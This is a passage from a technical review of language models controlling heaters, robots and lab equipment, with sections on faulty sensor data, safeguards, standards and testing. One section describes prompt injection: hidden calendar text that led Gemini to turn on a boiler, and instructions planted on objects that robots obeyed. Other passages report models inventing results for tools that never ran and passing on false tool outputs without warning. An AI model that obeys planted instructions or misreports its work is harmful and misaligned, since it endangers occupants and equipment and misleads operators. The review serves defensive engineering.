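Only one of these experiments used deliberately stale readings. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) had Llama 3 and a scripted planner direct a simulated robot arm to pick up and move a block. The readings were supposed to be up to 1.5 seconds old, but the simulation had only half a second of history. The block dropped 2.5 cm in that time, which is less than the gripper's 8 cm opening. Both planners succeeded in all 15 runs with stale readings, so the fault was too small to be very informative.

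Joy also made the gripper lose its hold. The language model and the scripted planner failed in exactly the same runs, and each succeeded in 33 of 60 runs overall, excluding runs with corrupted planner output. Both planners wrote their whole plan before the arm moved, so neither could respond when the block fell. The test therefore can't support Joy's conclusion that the language model has no reasoning deficit under such physical faults.

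In *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash steered a simulated wheeled robot. When given fabricated distance readings, the model moved or stopped the robot as those readings implied in every run, with no sign of cross-checking. A coded controller that brakes for obstacles would probably brake for false ones too. Dorzhiev didn't test one, so the result doesn't show that a language model is easier to fool than a coded controller.

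A false reading can do more harm than a missing one, because a missing value can trigger a fallback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found a similar pattern in software agents that use tools. Those that benefited from correct information could do worse with persistently misleading information than with none.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested GPT-4o on opening a simulated lockbox, with software that sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were true and did best when 40% were false. Each rate of false reports had only 30 trials, so the exact peak may be due to chance, but GPT-4o evidently made poor use of the true reports.

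When sensors disagree, a conventional control system can calculate which one is probably wrong. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a controller that uses alarms to estimate the probability that each sensor is compromised. The controller makes small test movements to help distinguish compromised sensors from working ones, then switches off the suspect sensor. On an inverted pendulum, this method clearly outperformed simpler ones, especially during long attacks.

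The closest experiment with language models tested what they do when a sensor and a user disagree. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters motion data indicating one activity and a user's statement indicating another. The sensor was always right, but the models followed the user 88.8% to 100% of the time on these tasks. Larger models did no better.

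The effect was weaker when the sensor data were easier to interpret, so it may be weaker for a plain "27 °C" than for a list of acceleration values. Still, an office controller faces the same kind of conflict when it receives a correct reading of 27 °C and an occupant's message that the room is freezing. The designer should decide in advance which source takes priority.

### Words where a number should be

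A language model reads data and instructions in the same prompt, so it may follow commands written in a sensor field, which a thermostat running ordinary code can't do. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated this problem on Google's Gemini assistant. Text hidden in a calendar entry led the assistant to turn on a boiler, open windows or switch on lights. The researchers rate the operational impact as minor because the user can easily reverse these actions, but someone has to notice them first, which is less likely if the house is empty.

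Dorzhiev tested a similar weakness by planting instructions in text that a robot reads off objects through its camera. Whether a model followed them depended on the model and the wording, and larger models weren't necessarily more resistant. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters followed all three kinds of instruction in every run, while a Llama 3 model with 8 billion ignored one kind every time. Software can block planted instructions in sensor fields by converting each reading to a number before writing the prompt. It can't do the same for an operator's notes, which have to be text.

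### Numbers close to a threshold

A correct reading can also cause trouble if the model compares it wrongly with a threshold. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known error in which models treat 9.11 as greater than 9.9. According to the review, this happens because models often split these numbers into tokens at the decimal point and then compare the last parts, 11 and 9.

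Suppose a thermostat switches on at 19.0 °C and off at 20.9 °C, and its readings have two decimal places. A model that consistently compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would treat 20.10 as higher than 20.9 and switch the heater off 0.8 °C too early. It would still switch the heater on at the right temperature, so the deadband would shrink from 1.9 to 1.1 °C and, if there were no delay, the heater would switch about 1.7 times as often. Writing the threshold as 20.90 should help, since 90 is larger than 10. The software could also do the comparison and give the model the result.

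It is hard to say how often current models make this mistake, because no one seems to have published a test of the latest models on plain decimals near a control threshold. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, which is harder than comparing two plain decimals. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right more than 92% of the time and made more errors when the numbers were close. Among open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best was right 70% of the time and the worst did no better than guessing.

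Long prompts may add to the problem. The numeracy review cites a 2024 study in which adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems reduced some models' performance by up to 65%. A building controller's prompt can contain dozens of readings, most of them irrelevant to any one decision.

### Noticing what a fixed rule misses

One advantage of a language model over a fixed rule is that it can detect contradictions nobody thought to write a check for. For example, if a humidifier is running and the air keeps getting drier, both readings may be within their normal ranges, but together they suggest a fault.

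*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 4,400 descriptions of smart homes, half of which contained an anomaly. Some descriptions were snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, and others were sequences of events.

| Model | Snapshots: anomalies found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: anomalies found | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
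| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5's result on snapshots is evidence that a model can spot many odd combinations without a specific rule for each. The result may overstate GPT-5's ability, because GPT-5 generated some of the normal examples. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Zou and colleagues didn't test a set of fixed rules on the same data, so we can't tell how many of the anomalies such rules would have missed.

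False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where anomalies are rare. If one snapshot in 100 contained an anomaly, GPT-5 would raise about eight false alarms for every correct one, and Gemini 3 Pro about 35. The models were also poor at identifying which devices were responsible. On a scale where 1 means exactly the right set of devices, the best score was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for sequences. Neubauer and colleagues similarly report that, in heating and cooling systems, a model can label faults almost perfectly while giving the wrong causes.

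Models sometimes miss or excuse contradictions that a simple rule would catch. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a location record put a person on foot at two places 7 km apart within ten minutes. That requires a speed of at least 42 km/h, which a speed check would reject. Some models accepted the record after a tool had checked only its times, and others excused the contradiction by saying the person was "likely in transit".

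Even a model that notices a problem may not act on it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models false results from web searches, other language models and computer code. For each kind of tool, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time on average. They sometimes questioned the result in their written reasoning, or even wrote the right answer there, but still passed the false one on, usually without a warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that an agent detected the error in about a third of them, but none of those detections led to a response that removed the error.

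These agents handled information, and nobody seems to have measured the same gap in a model that controls a heater. The oven's answer format could produce it, because the model could answer only 0 or 1. Even if it detected that a reading was stale, it could not report this and still had to choose a command.

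## Limits placed around the model

A model that controls equipment for months will sometimes give a wrong answer, and designers can limit the harm it does. Most of the methods are older than language models and work the same way with any model or prompt.

### From the sensor to the actuator

The table follows a reading from the sensor to the model, then the command from the model to the actuator.

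| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Age and range checks on readings | acting on a stale, missing or impossible value | a wrong value that looks normal |
| Last executed command in the prompt | chattering inside the deadband | the model ignores it |
| Fixed output format | stray text reaching the actuator | a well-formed wrong command |
| Coded fallback | no command when the model is silent or its answer is malformed | a wrong answer that passes the checks |
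| Minimum on and off times | rapid switching | slow swings, steady overheating |
| Limit on the rate of change | sudden jumps in power or setpoint | slow drift in the wrong direction |
| Watchdog timer | a heater left on by frozen software | software that keeps running and sends wrong commands |
| Hardware cut-out | overheating, whatever the software does | failure of the cut-out itself |

The age limit for readings depends on how fast the plant can change. In a room that warms by 0.5 °C per minute, a five-minute-old reading can be wrong by 2.5 °C. If the designer can accept an error of at most 1 °C, the software should reject readings older than two minutes.

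The output format should let the model report trouble, which the oven's 0-or-1 format did not. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models propose in industrial plants, counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. A heater's software could accept "fault" as a third answer and hand control to the coded fallback when the model gives it.

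### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

A designer could also write the limits into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares limits in the prompt with limits in code, using a system at Argonne National Laboratory that analyses X-ray data and can move motors. Before each move, five checks in code cover the permitted positions, the limit switches, the size of the move, its speed and how long the motor may run.

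The researchers tried to provoke unsafe moves with 50 scenarios on each of four models, using a simulated motor controller. With the rules only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, and nine of these commands were single moves that were too large. With the checks in code, there were no dangerous commands, as expected, because the code blocks the same moves that the study counts as violations. The 15 failures are more informative because they came from all four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

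The same software checks that a result the model reports comes from a tool that ran. The researchers had seen models describe a finished analysis, including file sizes, for commands that never ran. If the model writes a request for a tool and no tool runs, the software now rejects the answer and makes the model try again.

A check in code still needs the right information. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state of the machine and unsafe in another. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when a mixing tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. A checker that receives only the command gets identical text in both cases, so if it always gives the same answer, it is right in only one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because a checker that gives the first case's correct answer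 with probability q gives the second's with probability 1 − q, and the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1. A thermostat without a memory has the same problem in the middle of its deadband, where the temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heater should be on.

Taukoor and colleagues asked four small open models to allow or deny each command. Given only the command, one model always allowed it and another always denied it. When also given the rules and the machine's state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A program that applied the rules directly necessarily got all 15, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Where such rules exist, a designer therefore has little reason to use a language model as the checker. Taukoor and colleagues also mention a system in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine with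 no safety check in between.

### Six starts an hour

Suppose a model controls a compressor, and the software enforces a minimum on time and a minimum off time of five minutes each. After every start, the compressor runs for at least five minutes and then rests for at least five. Starts are therefore at least ten minutes apart:

60 / (5 + 5) = 6 starts per hour

This limit applies whatever the model outputs. Without it, a model that guessed "on" or "off" every ten seconds would switch the compressor about 180 times an hour. With the limit, the model would start the compressor about 5.8 times an hour. That protects the compressor from wear, but the compressor would still run about half the time, regardless of what the room needed.

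Because of the minimum on time, a heater that starts by mistake has to run for five minutes, which warms the example room by 2.5 °C. An overheating alarm must therefore be able to override this minimum. The minimum off time for a compressor should have no such exception, because its purpose is to prevent quick restarts.

The limit can fail after a crash if the software loses its record of when it last switched the compressor. After restarting, the program should treat the compressor as having just stopped and wait the full five minutes. The timer can also override the model's commands, so the prompt has to include whether the compressor is actually running.

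### Slower changes

For an adjustable heater or a setpoint, the equivalent safeguard limits the size of each change. If the software lets a setpoint move by at most 0.5 °C every 15 minutes, a mistaken change from 20 to 26 °C takes three hours, which leaves time for the model to produce a better answer or for a person to step in. The limit also slows correct changes, so warming an office from 16 to 20 °C in the morning would take at least two hours.

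Smoothing is a gentler method. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) describes a communications system in which a language model sets priorities and a power budget, and a conventional algorithm divides the power between channels. The system uses a moving average, so each new setting is a mixture of the old one and the model's proposal. If a room's thermostat used the same method and the proposal counted for 20%, a mistaken 6 °C jump would move the setpoint by only 1.2 °C at first. But if the model proposed the same wrong temperature ten times in a row, the setpoint would move 89% of the way to it. Smoothing therefore works best against isolated errors, and the software still needs fixed upper and lower limits, which the communications system has for its power budget. If the model fails altogether, that system's algorithm keeps using the last valid settings.

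### Watchdogs and cut-outs

A watchdog timer is a countdown that the control software has to keep restarting. If it reaches zero, the watchdog moves the actuator to its fail-safe state. The timer is most useful inside the actuator, as in the self-timing smart plug suggested for the London radiator.

The software should restart the countdown only after it has a fresh reading and a command that passed the checks. If another part of the program restarts it every few seconds, the control loop can freeze while the heater stays on. The countdown must also be longer than the model's slowest normal answer and shorter than the time the heater takes to cause harm. A room at 22 °C that warms by 0.5 °C per minute takes 16 minutes to reach 30 °C. GPT-3.5's slowest decision on the laboratory heaters took 73 seconds, so a five-minute countdown would meet both conditions.

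A hardware cut-out, such as a thermal fuse, interrupts the power supply when the heater gets too hot, and no software can override it. The cut-out needs its own sensor. It also needs its own switch, because the contacts of a worn relay can weld together and leave the heater on.

In its guidance on control systems, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises against protective trips that reset themselves, unless the designer can justify them. For example, if a heater's controller is stuck on and its cut-out closes again whenever the heater cools, the cut-out acts as the thermostat, and the temperature oscillates just below the dangerous level until the cut-out wears out.

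### Safety filters

A validator accepts or rejects a command, while a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to keep the plant in a safe set, the range of conditions the designer considers acceptable.

Take the example room with an adjustable heater. At full power it warms by 0.5 °C per minute, and with the heater off it cools at the same rate. At a power u between 0 and 1, the temperature therefore changes by u − 0.5 °C per minute. Suppose the room must not exceed 25 °C and each command runs for four minutes. At 23.5 °C, the filter calculates:

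23.5 + 4 × (u − 0.5) ≤ 25, so u ≤ 0.875

The filter passes a command from the model for 60% power unchanged but reduces a command for full power to 87.5%. An on-off heater has no 87.5% setting, so the filter would have to turn it off.

A filter interferes less if it checks more often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes a slow controller with a faster protective layer. If the filter in the example room checked every ten seconds, it could allow full power up to 24.9 °C.

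The calculation is reliable only if the plant model and the sensor are accurate. If the room actually warmed by 0.8 °C per minute, the filter would still allow full power at 23 °C, and the room would reach 26.2 °C four minutes later. If the thermometer may read 0.5 °C too low, the filter needs a safety margin, which reduces the permitted power at 23.5 °C from 87.5% to 75%. No margin helps if the reading is stuck at 18.1 °C, as it was in the London culture room, because the filter would allow full power indefinitely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the controller if they share a faulty sensor.

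A filter also needs a safe command to choose. If it is 30 °C outside, turning off the heater won't keep the room below 25 °C. *Physical AI* therefore includes among its requirements for a filter a feasible correction, fresh estimates with justified error limits, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

Another method hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the plant gets close to its limits. The handover has to happen early enough to allow for delays, and the rules for returning control need hysteresis. If a coded thermostat took over from the model at 24.5 °C and handed back at 24.4 °C, control could switch back and forth every few seconds. Handing back at 22 °C would prevent this.

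### What the stability template assumes

A filter protects one limit. Du and Chan ask when a whole control loop stays stable with a language model in it. Their answer for supervisory control has three parts:

- the model's setting = the ideal setting + an error
- the probability that the error is larger than ε is at most β(ε)
- the change in the command is at most L times the error

Here ε is any size of error, β gives the highest probability of exceeding it, and L is a constant that depends on the conventional controller. For example, the controller might add 20 percentage points of heater power for every degree below the setpoint. If the ideal setpoint is 21 °C and the model chooses 22 °C, the heater power is at most 20 points too high, so L is 20 points per degree.

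The template also needs a loop with input-to-state stability, which means that a limited disturbance can push the system only a limited distance and that the effect of the system's starting point fades with time. For example, a heated room gets somewhat colder when a window is slightly open and recovers once someone closes it. If a loop with ideal settings has this property, limited errors in the settings cause limited errors in the temperature. Du and Chan add that the limit on the temperature error grows with larger model errors and longer intervals between answers.

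They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the designer has to supply β and L for each system. Nobody knows β for language models in general. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its error rate can't be inferred from its own probabilities. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set statistical limits on future ones, may help, but Du and Chan find that it does not yet give the uniform limits the template needs.

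Rare large errors remain even when β is known. If one answer in 1,000 is badly wrong and the model answers every 15 minutes, the building gets a bad setpoint about every ten days.

On-off control doesn't satisfy the third part. Suppose a room is at 20.00 °C and the heater turns on when the temperature is below a threshold. The ideal threshold of 19.99 °C would keep the heater off, but the model chooses 20.01 °C, which turns it on. This error of 0.02 °C changes the command from 0 to 1, so L would have to be at least 50 per degree. If the two thresholds were only 0.002 °C apart, still on either side of the room temperature, L would have to be at least 500. For any constant we choose, a small enough error would require a larger one, so L doesn't exist.

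In direct control, we could treat the command itself as the model's setting. Then L is 1, but every error is as large as the heater's full power. The resulting limit on the temperature is the furthest that full power can push it, which is easier to calculate another way.

### If the heater never turns off

Many plants settle at a steady temperature whether the heater is always on or always off. With the heater always on, the temperature rises until the heat loss equals the heater's power, and no sequence of commands can push it higher. It also can't fall below the level it reaches with the heater always off. If the temperature starts between these two levels, it stays between them even if every command is late, random or invented.

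Suppose a room loses 50 W for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors. A 1,000 W heater can keep it at most 1,000 / 50 = 20 °C warmer. On a 0 °C winter night, the room stays between 0 and 20 °C whatever the model does, so the heater is only just powerful enough. On a 20 °C spring day, the same heater can bring the room to 40 °C, which is dangerously hot.

Before choosing a model or writing a prompt, a designer should check whether the equipment and everything around it can survive a heater stuck on. By the earlier estimate, the laboratory kit would settle at about 40 °C at half power, which should do no harm. The illustrative oven would climb towards 300 °C. The London room reached 32.3 °C when the radiator stayed on, above the 25 °C that the cultures tolerate.

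If the heater stays safe whatever the model does, a bad model can still waste energy, wear out the relay and make people uncomfortable. If it doesn't, the heater needs to be less powerful or have an independent cut-out, and a more accurate model cannot replace either.

This limit has exceptions. A running pump fills a tank until it overflows, a balanced pole falls over, and some chemical reactions produce more heat as they get hotter. The limit also applies to each part separately. A heater's surface can scorch a curtain while the room is at a comfortable 25 °C. Sunshine and other heat sources raise both ends of the range, so the calculation should assume the hottest likely day. Designers also need to consider what happens if equipment gets stuck off, particularly if it prevents frost or waters plants.

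### Safeguards for each role

| Arrangement | Effect of a wrong answer | Effect of no answer | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | a wrong command until the next answer | the last command continues | minimum times, fallback, watchdog, cut-out |
| Supervisory control | a poor setpoint that a working controller follows | the last setpoint continues | limits on the setpoint and its rate of change |
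| Model writes the controller | the same mistake at every step | none once the program is running | tests before use, then the usual cut-outs |

In supervisory control, the conventional controller will follow a dangerous setpoint unless the software rejects it. All three arrangements need a cut-out if the plant can't survive a stuck heater.

The designer must also decide how much authority the model gets. Misra and colleagues distinguish a model that only advises, one that proposes actions for a person to approve, and one that acts by itself within fixed limits. Poor sensor data can reduce a model's authority, but the model can't gain more by producing a justification for it. Misra and colleagues also judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that breaks the operating procedure or comes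 too late.

### How well models write controllers

*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how often controllers written by language models work. Its test, CoDyControlBench, contains 132 simulated systems with up to six moving parts, such as masses joined by springs. The controller has five seconds to bring every part to its target. Each model had three attempts and received the results of each attempt before making the next.

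For each system, the models designed a PID controller, or a variant of one, and a sliding-mode controller. The sliding-mode controller uses the error and its rate of change to calculate which way to push the system, a little like a relay.

| Model | Success overall | PID | Sliding mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 75.0% | 89.6% |
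| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | 40.2% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 50.0% | 34.6% | 65.4% |

Five of the six models did clearly better with sliding mode, which human engineers usually find harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its formulas give a model more structure to follow, whereas designing a PID controller requires searching for suitable numbers. However, the PID controllers that passed usually performed better.

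The lenient pass mark required a controller to stay within 2% of the target during the last second but allowed it to overshoot by up to 100%. A controller could swing a mass to 10 when the target was 5 and still pass. Oscillation within the 2% band at the end lowered the score but did not cause a failure. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a check of feasibility, not safety, and leave sensor noise, disturbances and actuator limits to future work.

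Those omissions may favour GPT-5.5. On systems with four or more moving parts, its PID controllers responded to an error about ten times as strongly as Qwen3.5's. Strong corrections work well in a clean simulation, but they amplify sensor noise and can make a loop with delay unstable. However, GPT-5.5 capped the controller's output in 98% of its designs for these systems, compared with 21% for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's controllers became unstable in only 0.2% of attempts, but 68.3% settled too far from the target.

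The researchers also used GPT-5.5's worked examples to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a computer beside a robot arm. The model tuned a PID controller for the arm, which uses air-powered artificial muscles, and the arm reached its target in all three trials. A version trained without the intermediate reasoning succeeded in one trial, but in the other two the arm stayed below the target and oscillated. Three trials are very few, but they show that a controller tuned this way can work on real hardware.

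Software can also check each new program. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes such a check for a laboratory instrument that traps ions. The software simulates the program and compares the result with fixed limits, without using a language model in the decision. In one test, it approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. It protects only the devices that the operator has listed, so any device left off the list has no limits.

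### Official guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the US and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers the computers that control physical equipment in critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because its output can be unreliable or made up.

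The sentence concerns decisions that protect people and property from physical harm. Deciding whether to shut down an overheating boiler is clearly one of them. Choosing an office setpoint between 20 and 23 °C usually isn't. For active control more generally, the agencies advise operators to limit what AI does without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delay. They also recommend:

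- checking first whether an established technology would do the job
- testing the system away from live equipment
- setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person
- sending data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the control network

The guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners also note that most international technical standards for AI were written with office computing in mind.

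A person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred.

### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to safety functions, which prevent a hazard or bring the equipment to a safe state when one begins. According to HSE, engineers start with the hazards and work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels the function must meet. This requirement covers everything the function depends on, including the sensor, the actuator and the power supply.

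The engineers then have to show that the finished system meets that level, and keep showing it through operation, maintenance and every modification. They also have to predict how often the system will fail, and the standard is stricter for parts whose behaviour is not well defined. These requirements would be very hard to meet with a language model, because its failure rate is unknown and a provider's update could change its behaviour without any change to the plant.

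IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as chemicals. HSE's *Discipline guidance* requires sites with major hazards to describe their measures under this standard or an equivalent one, and to show a direct link between each safety system and the hazard it protects against. A general instruction to "operate safely" in a prompt would not provide that link.

The ordinary controller does not have to meet these requirements if a separate system provides the protection. HSE then allows the owner to claim a failure rate for the controller no lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. HSE prefers the protective system to use simple technology and wants it to be sufficiently independent of the controller.

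A language model could in principle be the ordinary controller, but each time it overheats the equipment, the cut-out behind it has to work. Suppose the cut-out fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If a conventional thermostat overheats a tank once in ten years, the cut-out will fail to stop it about once in 10,000 years. If a model overheats the tank once a year, the cut-out will fail to stop it about once in 1,000 years. If the cut-out is needed more than once a year, HSE no longer treats it as a rarely used system, and engineers have to assess it by its dangerous failures per hour.

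## How to test a loop before trusting it

Testing is the only way for an engineer to find out how often the model overheats the equipment, and therefore how often a cut-out has to work. A good temperature record isn't enough to show that the model controls the equipment well, because the fallback may be issuing most of the commands. The procedure below compares the model with a coded controller, changes one condition at a time, and gives the model control of real equipment in stages.

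### Three runs on the same plant

For an on-off heater, the first comparison takes three runs:

1. A coded relay controls the heater and acts at once.
2. The same relay controls the heater, but the software holds back each command for as long as the model would take. The engineer records the model's inference times beforehand and replays them.
3. The model controls the heater.

All three runs need the same starting temperature, reading interval, minimum run times and weather. Then any difference between the first two comes from the delay, and any difference between the last two comes from the model's commands.

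In the example room, the relay switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. A one-minute delay widens the temperature swing from 2 to 3 °C and reduces the number of switches from 15 to 10 an hour. Suppose a model that takes a minute to answer also produces a 3 °C swing but switches 28 times an hour. The delay explains the wider swing, but the 18 extra switches an hour come from the model's commands.

For an adjustable heater, the baseline should be a PID controller tuned for this plant, including its delay, because a weak baseline can make a model look better than it is. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well language models tune controllers for four connected water tanks, using a score that combines tracking error with pump movement, where lower is better. A standard method that tunes each pump separately scored 28.6, worse than the 22.7 for no feedback at all. A language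 model's settings scored 12.0 after refinement by a numerical optimiser, but an older method that fits a controller to data from a single experiment scored 11.1 after the same refinement.

The test must also be hard enough that a bad controller fails it. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers that AI agents write, checks each task with two controllers before using it. The best controller known for the task should pass, and one that does nothing must fail. For example, a heating test needs a day cold enough that leaving the heater off fails.

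### Separating the model from its software

The software that writes the prompt, checks the answer and decides when to retry also affects the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks this software often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. On one programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other when they used the same software. Changing only the software raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

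A heater decision is much simpler than a programming task, so the effect may be smaller. But the two remedies that Zhang and colleagues propose also work for heaters. An engineer can use the same software for every model, or test every combination of model and software. For example, an engineer could test two models, each with readings to one decimal place and to two. If both models switch the heater more often with two decimals, the format is the likely cause. If only one does, that model probably has trouble comparing such numbers.

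### The measures

The engineer needs a log of the temperature and of the commands the heater carried out. A separate program should record the temperature every few seconds, because a log with one entry per model decision misses what happens while the model is working.

In these formulas, T is the temperature, S the setpoint, L and U the lower and upper limits of the acceptable band, u the executed command, n the number of evenly spaced samples and H the length of the run in hours.

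- switches per hour = (number of times u changes) / H
- shortest interval = the smallest time between one change of u and the next
- time in band = (number of samples with L ≤ T ≤ U) / n
- mean absolute error = (sum of |T − S|) / n
- overshoot = highest T after an upward setpoint step − new S
- fallback share = (steps on which the fallback chose the command) / (all steps)
- worst excursion = the furthest T goes above U or below L during the whole run

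For an on-off heater, overshoot is measured from the switch-off threshold instead of the setpoint. The test also needs to record the shortest interval between switches, because an hourly count can hide a burst. Ten switches spaced six minutes apart are harmless, but ten within one minute can damage a compressor, and both give the same hourly count.

The mean error has to be absolute, because errors above and below the setpoint cancel in a signed mean, as they did in GPT-4o mini's run on the laboratory heater.

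Counting changes is less useful for an adjustable heater, because it rarely repeats exactly the same power. The total movement, the sum of |u − previous u|, works better. Shu and colleagues add 0.75 times the total movement of the pumps to the tracking error. They chose the smallest weight at which the best controller stopped switching the pumps between their extremes.

### Why the usual scores miss chattering

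As in the office example, rapid switching can leave energy use unchanged and even reduce the average temperature error.

Decision accuracy also hides chattering. A model that decides every second and breaks the hold rule in 1% of its answers is 99% accurate, but it adds 36 switches an hour to the 15 that the example room needs. If it decides once a minute, the same error rate adds fewer than one switch an hour. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the number of decisions per hour and the temperatures at which the errors occur.

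### One change at a time

After the three basic runs, the engineer repeats the delayed-relay and model runs with one condition changed, then restores that condition before changing another. The engineer should set the acceptance limits before the model runs. Wei and colleagues take theirs from physics or an existing controller, so that a model's own result can't lower the standard.

| Change | How to test it | Sign of a problem with the model or prompt |
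|---|---|---|
| Setpoint step | raise both thresholds by 2 °C, later lower them | more overshoot than the relay, or use of the old thresholds |
| Noise near a threshold | add random errors of about 0.2 °C | more switches than the relay |
| Slower answers | double the recorded times, then shuffle them | a larger decline than the relay's |
| Lost calls | drop one call in ten, then all calls for 20 minutes | none, because this tests the fallback |
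| Changed plant | cut heater power by 20%, then increase heat loss by 30% | a larger decline than the relay's |
| Reworded prompt | state the same rule in five ways | different commands for the same reading |
| New model version | replay recorded situations, then repeat the basic runs | any command that has become wrong |
| Odd inputs | send each kind once with the heater on and once with it off | an ordinary command when the rule requires "fault" |

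The plant has to keep running while the model works. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on three games that advance at a fixed rate and apply a default action when an answer is late. Agents that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when they had plenty of time and 0.05 when they had little. Wen and colleagues measured time by the tokens the model produces, which makes runs repeatable on different computers. A heater test should use real seconds, because a token count leaves out network delays and queues at the provider.

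When delay varies, a rare slow answer does the most harm if it comes as the temperature crosses a threshold. If one answer in 100 takes several minutes and the temperature crosses a threshold 15 times an hour, a slow answer will coincide with a crossing about once every seven hours. A one-hour test would probably miss this, so the engineer should also delay the answer at one crossing by the longest delay recorded.

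A controller that performs well on the original plant may fail after small changes to it. In Wei and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid robot, three controllers met the targets for speed and overall score, but all three failed when the motors were 20% weaker. In another task that also required robustness, two of nine attempts produced a controller that passed.

Rewording the prompt can reveal hints that the engineer gave the model by accident. Shu and colleagues first credited their model with working out how strongly each pump should respond, but later found that the example in the prompt's answer format suggested the solution. With a neutral example, the model still beat the simplest methods but no longer reliably found that solution. A heater prompt with "1" as its example answer could similarly bias the model toward heating, so the test should include a version with "0".

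Engineers need a permanent set of test cases for model updates. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend logging the model version with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update. They accept an update if the validator approves the new commands, even if the wording has changed. The oven's commands must also match the relay's, because its validator accepts any 0 or 1. The tutorial includes two free simulated plants, a mixing module and a chemical reactor, in which engineers can trigger faults such as a failing pump or a gradual loss of cooling.

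### A thousand steps without an error

If a model makes mistakes at random with probability p, the chance of n correct steps in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect run at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the formula is close to 3/n, so for 1,000 steps, p is 0.3%. At one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day, that still allows about four errors a day. Showing that errors occur less than once every 30 days would take about 130,000 correct decisions in a row, which is 90 days of continuous operation.

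Wei and colleagues apply the same formula to whole simulated runs. Forty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. The agents in their study could test their controllers on five starting conditions before submitting them. In 42 of the 115 sessions that failed, the controller had looked good on those five.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but consecutive decisions in a heating loop aren't. As in the oven, the same few situations keep coming back. With greedy decoding, the model should repeat any mistake each time the same situation returns, and a mistake at a reading that never comes up stays hidden. It is safer to count whole runs rather than single decisions, with different weather, noise and starting temperatures in each run.

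### A sweep of every reading

For a simple thermostat, the engineer can avoid most of these statistics by testing every possible prompt. Readings from 0 to 40 °C with one decimal place give about 400 values, or about 800 cases with two possible last commands. At GPT-4o's 4.3 seconds per decision on the laboratory heater, testing them all would take just under an hour and produce a complete list of the cases in which the model disagrees with the coded law.

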